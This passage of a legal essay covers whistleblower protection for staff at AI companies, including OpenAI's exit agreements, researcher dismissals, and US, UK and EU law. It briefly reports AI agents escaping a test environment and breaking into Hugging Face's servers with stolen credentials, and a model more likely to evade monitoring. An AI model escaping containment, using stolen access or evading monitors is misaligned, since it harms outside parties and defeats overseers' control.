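On 17 May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation in Vox of OpenAI's exit agreements, which allowed the company to cancel former employees' vested equity. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known the agreements allowed it. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about these provisions and approved them. OpenAI dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from theirs, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Anthropic had used similar clauses in its severance agreements. Sam McCandlish,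 one of its founders, wrote in July that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

Kokotajlo was worried about OpenAI's priorities, a hazard that broke no law. The company backed down a day after the article appeared, before any court or regulator had acted. Whether a court would have enforced the agreements is a question of contract law, but they had kept people quiet for years without being tested in court. OpenAI's promises did not stop other developers from proposing the same terms.

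### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and Daniel Ziegler, a former OpenAI engineer, organised an open letter in June 2024. Its 13 signatories called ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient and asked AI companies to commit to four principles. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, would give staff an anonymous way to report concerns, and would support a culture of open criticism. They would also not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

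None of these principles depends on a breach of law, so they would cover a warning like the tester's. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because competitors can read whatever an employee publishes.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who still leads a research team there, was the only current employee to sign by name. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, compared a right to warn to fire alarms in schools.

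OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Its spokesperson pointed to an anonymous 24-hour hotline, open since April, and to a new safety and security committee. Google did not respond to reporters.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally prevented staff from warning regulators about serious AI risks. The SEC does not regulate AI safety, so the whistleblowers had to frame their safety concern as a breach of the SEC's rule on confidentiality agreements. If the complaint succeeded, the SEC could punish OpenAI for the agreements, but the dangers that staff wanted to report would remain lawful. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

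The complaint drew the attention of five senators, who wrote to Altman that month. In the letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, they asked who OpenAI's whistleblowing channels reported to and whether independent experts could test its systems before release. NDTV reported that OpenAI pledged in reply not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

### A dismissal and two resignations

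In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. She had warned that the feature would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were too weak. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI told her she was dismissed for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and it said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She denied discriminating against anyone. In *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), the campaign group Demand Progress nonetheless treated the case as evidence that AI companies ignore safety warnings for profit.

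Her warning that adult mode would harm users was about a lawful hazard. Her warning about child exploitation came closer to describing a crime, since sexual material involving children is illegal, but weak safeguards alone do not prove that a company has broken the law. The order of events doesn't prove why OpenAI dismissed her, and a court would have to examine both explanations.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them.

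No law forbids companies to race to build more powerful AI, so Coxon was also describing a lawful hazard. He could warn about it in general terms, whereas the tester could not share her results without revealing company secrets. Anthropic itself had warned of "existential risks to humanity" when it filed to sell shares to the public. Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay for reported violations. Like the SEC's awards, this would pay nothing for a warning about lawful conduct, such as Coxon's.

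David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. A complaint about culture does not allege a breach of law, though an accusation that the company had published false safety reports might have.

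### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Kokotajlo, Coxon and Robinson were leaving when they spoke publicly, much like the tobacco witnesses. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni still worked on safety at OpenAI when the company began to investigate them.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

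A separate dispute concerned Astra, a new OpenAI model. Researchers can sometimes catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Astra's design improved its performance but left less of that reasoning visible to humans. On 1 September a news site reported on the security concerns this raised, and OpenAI suspected a leak.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the investigation. OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and found that some of the messages were set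 to disappear. It dismissed all three on 1 October.

OpenAI said the safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns, saying in a statement, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns" (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026).

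The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to the news site and said they had not dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote.
- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody had done so.
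- Balesni said that OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

Either account, or parts of both, could be true. A company may legitimately keep its model designs secret, and an employee who reveals them breaks a promise even if the motive is safety. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three disclosed, and the deleted messages make it harder to prove or disprove a leak. Written reasons given at the time would have made the accounts easier to compare.

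OpenAI had an earlier dispute of this kind in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

### Was anyone breaking the law?

A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would probably have committed a crime, but it is much less clear whether the law would hold a developer responsible for agents that did so without instructions. In their letter, however, the three researchers mainly urged OpenAI to keep its advanced models monitorable and to honour its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company. Those warnings were about a hazard that was lawful, at least under American law.

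In questions published on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had released Astra after acknowledging that it would be harder to monitor and more likely to try to evade monitoring (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). When no rule forbids a company's choice, asking the company to justify it is often all a legislator can do.

Months before an agent broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives described this exchange in a letter to Altman on 29 October, citing the *New York Times*. When the two employees spoke up, they would have struggled to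 name a law that the company was violating, but after the July break-in the same information was evidence about a possible crime.

The representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, called the three dismissed researchers "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to continue a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They set a deadline of 13 November. But Democrats were in the minority in the House, so, like Henry Waxman after he lost his chairmanship, they could not issue a subpoena by themselves. No court or agency is publicly known to have ruled on the dismissals.

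### Company whistleblowing policies

A company can promise to protect warnings that the law does not, so its policy may be the first place to look for protection when disclosing a lawful hazard. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. The policy forbids retaliation and states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC.

AIWI found three weaknesses in OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that an employee cannot enforce. OpenAI does not rule out using attorney-client privilege to keep its internal investigations out of court. It is also unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from executives and the legal and human resources departments.

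According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026, although Anthropic had promised to follow. That month's edition of the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies out of ten on whether their secrecy agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic scored 10, and OpenAI and Google scored 7. Five others, including Meta and xAI, scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection, so a zero may not mean that a company's agreements are restrictive.

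The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Companies may prefer a policy to a statute partly because they can interpret and change a policy themselves.

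OpenAI already had a policy against retaliation when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and it maintains that it did not retaliate. If the company decides what counts as a breach of its own policy, an employee who disagrees needs somewhere else to take the complaint. An internal hotline would at least give the tester a second hearing after her managers overruled her. It would be more useful if its staff could delay a release and did not report to those managers.

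### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator such as METR can examine a danger without first finding that anyone broke the law, and its staff can understand technical evidence that a general regulator might not. Its findings can also reach legislators. When members of Congress asked about the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI referred them to assessments by METR and Redwood Research, according to Representative Casar's office.

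The AI developer largely decides what an outside evaluator may see. An employee who tells an evaluator more than the company has approved is disclosing confidential information, and whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to managers and public authorities, not to private evaluators. The evaluator may also hesitate to use the information because it depends on the company for future access.

Korbak's dispute with OpenAI illustrates the problem, whoever is right about the facts. His job was to give METR information, and OpenAI's rules determined how much he could give. An employee in that position should ask for written permission specifying what she may share. The tester would benefit most from an evaluator in version B, where few other outsiders could check her results. But if her managers refused to involve one, she would have no right to contact it herself.

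### The White House accord

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, two days before the dismissals. One of its four commitments is for companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they have no legal force.

Critics saw the dismissals as evidence that such promises are weak. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three people who campaign for AI whistleblowers, argues that under voluntary rules a company shares only what it wants to. The piece points out that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The criticism is fair only if the researchers shared what they were allowed to share, which OpenAI disputes. The company said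 on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, so it had not abandoned the commitment.

The accord could still help someone worried about a lawful hazard if it leads companies to give evaluators access before a release, because an evaluator might then find the danger without any employee having to take a risk. But the accord does not give employees a legal right to contact the evaluator.

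Suppose the tester's company had signed the accord and then refused to let any evaluator examine her model. The Whistleblowing International Network's proposal would protect her if she reported that the company had broken its public promise. A rule that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not, because breaking a morally binding promise is not in itself against the law.

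## Employment laws that protect warnings of danger

Some general employment laws already use a danger test, so they could protect someone like the tester, whose company has broken neither a law nor a promise. These laws differ in how likely the danger must be, what the employee must believe and whom she may tell.

### Federal employees

The danger test with the most case law covers US federal employees. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of any of lawbreaking, abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* excludes from protection most communications about lawful policy decisions, but not those the employee reasonably believes reveal such a danger.

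The leading case concerns Teresa Chambers, then chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. Her superiors put her on leave within days after the article appeared and dismissed her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, rejected her whistleblower claim because reasonable people could disagree about police budgets.

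In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Board had wrongly applied its test for gross mismanagement to a disclosure of danger. The court said to consider instead how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur and how severe it would be. A harm that could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions" does not qualify. The court also cited two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained that the agency was not doing enough for the environment would not be protected, but an engineer at a nuclear regulator who alleged that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate would be.

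Two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to what Chambers had said. It protected her statement that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. She had named a place, a cause and a harm that had already happened. The court did not protect her statement that she had asked for $8 million more, because the figure itself revealed no danger. In January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the Board ordered the government to reinstate her.

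The court asks whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion as the employee, so the employee does not have to be right. It counted Chambers's experience in public safety in her favour.

Federal employees can sometimes take a warning to the press, as Chambers did. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was withdrawing marshals from some long-distance flights to save money. The law does not protect public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits, but the court held that a prohibition in an agency's own regulation did not remove protection.

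### Employees of federal contractors

Two federal provisions extend the danger test to employees of private companies that work for the government. The U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016) covers employees of most federal contractors and grant recipients, and its *Contractor employees* (2023) covers those working under Defense Department and NASA contracts.

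This could matter a great deal for AI, because in mid-2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If the tester's employer held such a contract, she might be protected for warning of a danger even in California, where the general whistleblower statute protects only reports of breaches of law.

It is unclear whether the danger must relate to the contract. Most of the protected subjects do, such as gross mismanagement of a contract or a violation of law related to one. The danger category has no such limit, and the defence provision lists it separately. A plain reading would therefore protect a warning about a model that the government never bought. But *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a summary by the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency (USAID), describes the protection as covering disclosures "about a Federal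 grant or contract". An employer would probably argue for that narrower reading, or say that the contract belonged to a subsidiary for which the tester did not work.

Her protection would also depend on whom she told. The law covers disclosures to members of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, contract officials, law enforcement and courts, but not to journalists. Inside the company, it covers only disclosures to people responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, which might not include her own managers. She would have three years to complain to the relevant inspector general, and could sue if the agency denied relief or took no action within 210 days. No employment agreement can waive these rights, but they do not apply to work for intelligence agencies.

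### New York

New York's Labor Law section 740 covers private employees. To be protected before 2022, an employee had to report a violation of law "which violation creates and presents a substantial and specific danger" to the public. In *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003), the New York Appellate Division required proof of an actual violation, so a reasonable mistake about the law was not enough. In *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, an employee said his employer kept failing to check that applicants could legally work in the United States, and the court dismissed his claim because this did not endanger the public.

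The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2021) replaced the words "which violation creates and presents" with "or that the employee reasonably believes poses", so the law now protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is either a violation or a danger. It also extended protection to former employees and independent contractors, doubled the time limit for suing to two years and allowed punitive damages for wilful, malicious or wanton retaliation.

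The current law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (2022), protects disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include any government agency, court or police officer, and any state or federal legislator or member of their staff. Before going to a public body, employees must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem. They can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

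### Illinois and New Jersey

Illinois added a danger test to its *Whistleblower Act* in January 2025. The Act protects an employee who tells a government agency, a supervisor, a company officer or a board member about a practice that she believes in good faith "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". According to an article in the National Law Review, Illinois courts had not yet defined "good faith belief", and it may be easier to show than a reasonable belief. An honest but poorly founded fear might therefore be enough.

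The legislature left the illegality test in two other parts of the Act. The Act protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity only if she believes it would break the law. It also forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting violations to the government, but not policies that stop them from reporting lawful dangers. An Illinois tester could report a dangerous model, but might lose her job for refusing to work on it.

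New Jersey does roughly the opposite. Under *Retaliatory action prohibited* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023), a disclosure to a supervisor or public body is protected only if it concerns a violation of law, fraud or a crime, unless a healthcare professional is reporting poor patient care. But any employee may object to, or refuse to take part in, a practice that the employee reasonably believes is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment.

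In *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), the New Jersey Supreme Court applied this rule to a Mobil toxicologist who objected to the amount of benzene, a carcinogen, in petrol sold by the company's Japanese affiliate. The court upheld a jury verdict for him although the people at risk lived in Japan. A tester in New Jersey who objected to a release could rely on the same rule if she could identify a clear public policy against it. The rule on disclosures would not protect her if the company dismissed her for sending a public authority a memo about lawful conduct.

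Ganz and Koch write that only a few states protect reports of danger where no law has been broken, which is consistent with the statutes. At least three states, New York, Illinois and Maine, do so for private employees in general. Maine protects good-faith reports, to an employer or a public body, of practices that would put the health or safety of the employee or "any other individual" at risk. New Jersey protects objections and refusals in such cases, but not reports. Colorado protects employees who raise concerns about significant workplace threats to health or safety, which may not include a threat that a product poses to strangers. Including laws that cover only public employees or healthcare workers would raise the count, but those laws would not help someone at an AI company.

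### The United Kingdom

The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act, protects workers in Britain who warn of danger. Section 43B covers information that the worker reasonably believes tends to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". A separate item covers damage to the environment, and neither item requires a breach of law.

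Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, a requirement Parliament added to exclude purely private disputes. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal told tribunals to consider, among other things, how many people the disclosure affects and how seriously. A warning about deaths in hospitals would easily meet this requirement.

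The conditions become stricter as the information moves further from the employer.

| Recipient | What the worker must show as well |
|---|---|
| Her employer, or a lawyer from whom she seeks advice | Nothing more |
| A "prescribed person", meaning an official body on a government list | She reasonably believes that the matter falls within that body's listed remit and that the information is substantially true |
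| Anyone else, such as a journalist | She reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and acts reasonably. She has also already told her employer or a prescribed person, or expects retaliation if she does, or expects the employer to hide evidence where no prescribed person exists |
| Anyone else, if the problem is exceptionally serious | The same belief, motive and reasonableness, but she need not have told anyone first |

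The list of prescribed persons includes the Information Commissioner, for data protection, and the Health and Safety Executive, for certain dangers that work activities pose to the public. It also includes members of the House of Commons, for matters within any listed body's remit. The list in force in 2025 did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. A worker who warned the Institute would therefore have to meet the same conditions as one who warned a newspaper, although a tribunal would consider who received the information when deciding whether she had acted reasonably.

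Section 43J makes any agreement void to the extent that it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. This rule is stronger than section 740, which does not mention confidentiality agreements. British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

### Ireland, France and Australia

Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act 2014 uses almost the same words as British law about endangering health or safety, but it has no public interest test and presumes that a disclosure qualifies until someone proves otherwise. The Act excludes matters that it is the worker's or the employer's job to detect, which might worry the tester's Dublin colleague. But the exclusion does not apply to something the employer itself did or failed to do, such as deciding to release or use a dangerous model. Ireland also has a Protected Disclosures Commissioner,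 who can pass a report to a suitable authority, so the absence of an AI regulator from the official list matters less than in Britain.

France's 2016 law on transparency and corruption, known as Sapin II, defines a whistleblower as someone who in good faith, and without direct payment, reports a crime, a breach of law or "a threat or harm to the general interest". The original version required the threat or harm to be serious, but Parliament removed that requirement in 2022 and allowed whistleblowers to go directly to an outside authority. Whistleblowers may also go public about information learned at work if the danger to the general interest is imminent or obvious, such as when there is a risk of irreversible harm.

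Australia's Corporations Act protects people with reasonable grounds to suspect that a company or its staff have engaged in conduct that "represents a danger to the public or the financial system". The Act lists such conduct separately from offences, and according to guidance from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a significant risk to public safety can qualify even if no law has been broken. But to be protected, people must report to ASIC, another designated authority, a lawyer, the company's auditor or certain people in the company, such as a director or senior manager. A report to an ordinary line manager may not qualify. The Act protects whistleblowers who go to a journalist or member of parliament about a "substantial and imminent danger" only if they have already reported to a regulator and given it written notice.

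### Can an unlikely catastrophe be "specific"?

Suppose the tester believes there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that an attacker will use the model within a year to disable hospital networks, killing 30 people. The expected toll is 0.03 deaths. If the attack would instead kill a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000, and it would seem strange for the law to ignore the warning.

In 2008, the Federal Circuit explained that the likelihood and timing of a harm determine how specific the danger is, while its severity determines how substantial the danger is. A danger must be both specific and substantial, so, taken literally, the test does not allow even enormous severity to make up for a harm being too unlikely or too distant.

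The court's own examples are more favourable to the tester. A reactor with inadequate cooling may run for years without an accident, yet the Senate report treated the engineer's warning as an obvious case for protection. One earlier decision that the Federal Circuit cited in 2010 concerned a body armour designer who warned that the armour could not withstand the mines soldiers would face. That harm depended on an enemy laying a mine, much as the harm the tester warns of depends on an attacker. In *Aquino v. Department of Homeland Security*, an administrative judge found that a worker had revealed a substantial and specific danger by raising concerns about the removal of line barriers from a screening checkpoint. These employees could identify what was unsafe and how it might harm people, and nothing in the decisions suggests that they had to calculate a probability.

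The comparison is limited because soldiers at war were quite likely to meet mines, whereas the tester's attacker would have to choose this model, bypass its safeguards and get into a hospital's systems. She could make that sequence less speculative with evidence that criminals already attack hospitals. In 2024, a ransomware attack on a London blood-testing company disrupted care at several hospitals, and one of them later confirmed that the delays had contributed to a patient's death. Her own test results would also show how much easier the model makes such an attack.

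On this reading, "specific" mainly means that the employee can describe a concrete route to harm, and a low but real probability does not necessarily rule out protection. A prediction that AI might one day escape human control, which is closer to what Jacob Coxon warned of, would probably not qualify because it includes no particular system, victims or time.

British law raises the same problem through the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employer is "likely" to breach a legal duty only if a breach is more probable than not. An employer could argue that the same standard applies to danger. But section 43B asks whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, not whether someone is likely to be hurt. A company endangers patients as soon as it releases a tool that makes attacks on their hospitals much easier, even if an attack on any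 given hospital is improbable. This reading fits the wording better than the employer's, though a tribunal might not adopt it.

In Britain, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to be capable of showing one of the listed problems. The tester's results would meet this requirement more easily than a general complaint about safety culture. France's wording, "threat", is the most generous because it doesn't require harm to be likely.

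### Trivial and mistaken warnings

Employers object that a vague legal test for danger invites weak reports. Almost any product poses some danger, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could protect herself by raising a safety concern first. The laboratory experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues supports this worry, because easy protection made reports less informative. Managers also cannot know in advance which dangers a court will consider substantial.

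The usual reply is that the law can require reasonable belief, which excludes fears with no evidence behind them, and limit who may receive a report, which reduces the damage from a mistaken one. If an engineer wrongly tells a regulator that a model is dangerous, the regulator can check and do nothing. If she publishes the details, the company cannot take them back, and an attacker might learn from them. LawAI suggests that an AI law could protect only reports to a designated government office able to keep trade secrets secure. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in American AI legislation because it would be unprecedented in the United States. That overstates the case, since federal employees such as Chambers already have this protection in some circumstances.

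The reply is convincing for New York, where an employee needs a reasonable belief and usually has to warn a supervisor first. A court there may also order an employee to pay the employer's legal costs if her claim had no basis in law or fact. The reply is less convincing for Illinois if "good faith" turns out to mean only honesty. These rules also do not stop an employee from raising a reasonable concern to delay a dismissal that she deserves. The protection then depends on whether the court can determine why the employer acted. Both states allow the employer to defend itself by showing that it had other grounds.

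Getting warnings early also means accepting some mistaken reports. Under New York's old rule, the employee bore the whole risk of being wrong about the law. An employee who had to be right about a future disaster would bear an even greater risk, because she could prove her case only after people had died.

### The tester in New York and her colleague in London

If the tester worked in New York, section 740 would give her a good case in version A, where the company is about to release the model. She told her managers and they overruled her, so she met the requirement to notify a supervisor. She could send her memo to any public authority. Her employer could not defend itself by arguing that finding dangers was her job, because the law applies "whether or not" the disclosure was within her duties. She would still have to persuade a court that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial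 and specific. A danger of thirty deaths is substantial, and her test results identify a particular system, a method of attack and a set of victims.

The company would argue that its experts had reviewed the same results and disagreed. That would not defeat her claim under the Federal Circuit's reasoning, since a danger can qualify even when reasonable people differ about the policy that causes it. New York courts do not have to follow that reasoning, but section 740 uses the same phrase. If she won, the court could order the company to reinstate her and compensate her for lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration", a term broad enough to support a claim for lost shares.

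Version B is considerably weaker, because an attacker would first need access to a model the company uses only internally. A judge might well find that speculative. The employee would need evidence that an attacker could get access, such as poor security, many staff with permission to use the model, or earlier attempts to steal it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would help a little, since it showed that a system under test can do damage outside the company testing it.

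Her London colleague would rely on section 43B. If the company dismissed her for reporting the danger to her own managers, she would need only a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety was likely to be endangered and that reporting the danger was in the public interest. She would not need a minimum period of service. Within seven days of losing her job, she could also ask the tribunal for an order that keeps her contract and pay in place until the hearing.

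The company's argument would be stronger if it dismissed her for the memo. If she sent it to the AI Security Institute and that body was still not on the prescribed list, she would have to meet the conditions for telling "anyone else". The tester's earlier complaint to managers in California would not count as hers, so she should have raised the matter herself first. She would face an easier test if she sent the memo to the Health and Safety Executive and reasonably believed that the danger fell within its remit, although its inspectors mostly deal with physical workplaces. She might do best to send it to a member of parliament, who could at least question the minister responsible for the institute, but that route also depends on the matter falling within some listed body's remit. In version B her choice of recipient would raise the same problems, and she would also have difficulty showing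 that a model confined to the company was "likely" to endanger anyone.

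## The EU Whistleblower Directive and the AI Act

The tester's colleague in Dublin can rely on Irish law, which protects warnings of danger, and on rights that originate in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets results that member states must achieve through their own laws, and this one gave them until December 2021 to do so. It is a minimum standard, so countries may protect more reports than it requires, as Ireland and France do.

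The Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its reasons, begin with workers who learn of "threats or harm to the public interest". This is close to the Council of Europe's definition of whistleblowing. The binding articles are narrower. Under Article 1, the Directive aims to improve the enforcement of EU law, so it uses the illegality test. Since August 2026, however, the laws it helps to enforce have included the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Some duties in that Act are broad enough to cover dangers that no specific rule forbids.

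### Which breaches count

The Directive protects reports about listed areas of EU law, including financial services, product and transport safety, the environment, nuclear safety, food, public health, consumer protection, and data and network security. It also covers reports of breaches of competition rules and fraud against the EU budget. The list does not include working conditions.

Within these areas, Article 5 defines breaches as unlawful conduct or conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose of the rules". An employee can report reasonable suspicions about breaches that "are very likely to occur", as well as attempts to hide breaches.

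A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and falls within the Directive's scope. She keeps her protection if she is reasonably mistaken about either, and her motives are irrelevant. The Directive also covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, so many people whom American statutes leave out would qualify.

### Recipients, proof and documents

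An employee may report to her employer or directly to a public authority. Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months. Authorities have the same deadlines but may take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases.

The Directive protects public disclosure only in certain situations. An employee may go public if she has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. She may also go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach could be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or achieve little. The recitals treat disclosures to elected officials and civil society organisations as public, so an employee who took her evidence to a member of parliament, or to a non-profit evaluator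 such as METR, might have to meet these conditions.

Danger affects whom a whistleblower may tell about a breach, but a danger that involves no breach falls outside the Directive, however imminent it is.

Under the Directive, once a whistleblower shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Korbak says that OpenAI gave him its reasons for dismissal only orally. An employer in the EU that did this after a protected report would need much better evidence than that in court.

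She is also immune from liability for disclosing confidential information if she reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal the breach. No contract can waive this right. The immunity extends to how she obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it. According to the recitals, it can cover an employee who copies documents, takes them off the premises or reads a colleague's emails, but not one who hacks into a system. Merrell Williams, who copied a tobacco company's papers at its law firm, would have had a weaker claim to immunity, because the Directive does not override lawyer-client confidentiality.

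### Lawful conduct that defeats the purpose of a law

The Directive comes closest to covering lawful hazards in the words "object or purpose". Recital 42 links these words to what the EU's Court of Justice calls abusive practices, which are acts that "do not appear to be unlawful in formal terms" but defeat the purpose of the law.

One of the court's leading cases on abuse, *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), concerned a German company that exported potato products to Switzerland, claimed the EU's export subsidy and then brought the goods straight back. The company had met the formal conditions for the subsidy. The court held that claiming it could still be abuse if the purpose of the rules had not been achieved and the company had created the conditions artificially to get the money.

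An AI developer could do something similar under the AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. If a developer divided one training run into two on paper so that neither part passed the threshold, an employee who reported it would have a good claim to protection, even if each part complied with the letter of the Act.

But most lawful hazards don't involve evading a rule. In the 1990s 3M was not evading a limit on PFOS, because no limit existed. Article 5 refers to the purpose of the rules in particular EU laws, and the recital ties the phrase to the case law on abuse. It can extend a rule to conduct that evades it, but only where a rule already exists. An employee might still argue that anything dangerous defeats the purpose of EU safety laws, since they all aim to protect health, and the AI Act names a high level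 of protection of health and safety among its aims. That reading would turn the illegality test into a danger test, which is hard to reconcile with the text.

### How the AI Act turns a danger into a breach

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a problem with an AI system could rely on the Directive only if the problem also involved a breach of a law the Directive already covered, such as one on product safety or data protection.

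The most useful duty for a whistleblower is in Article 55, which covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) gives the wording, under which providers must test such models, including by trying to make them misbehave, document the tests, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" from a model's development, release or use. In the definition quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable effects on matters such as public health and safety, and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

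With that duty in place, a warning like the tester's could become a report of a breach as follows:

1. The company releases a general-purpose model in the EU that is capable enough to count as posing systemic risk. Its headquarters can be anywhere.
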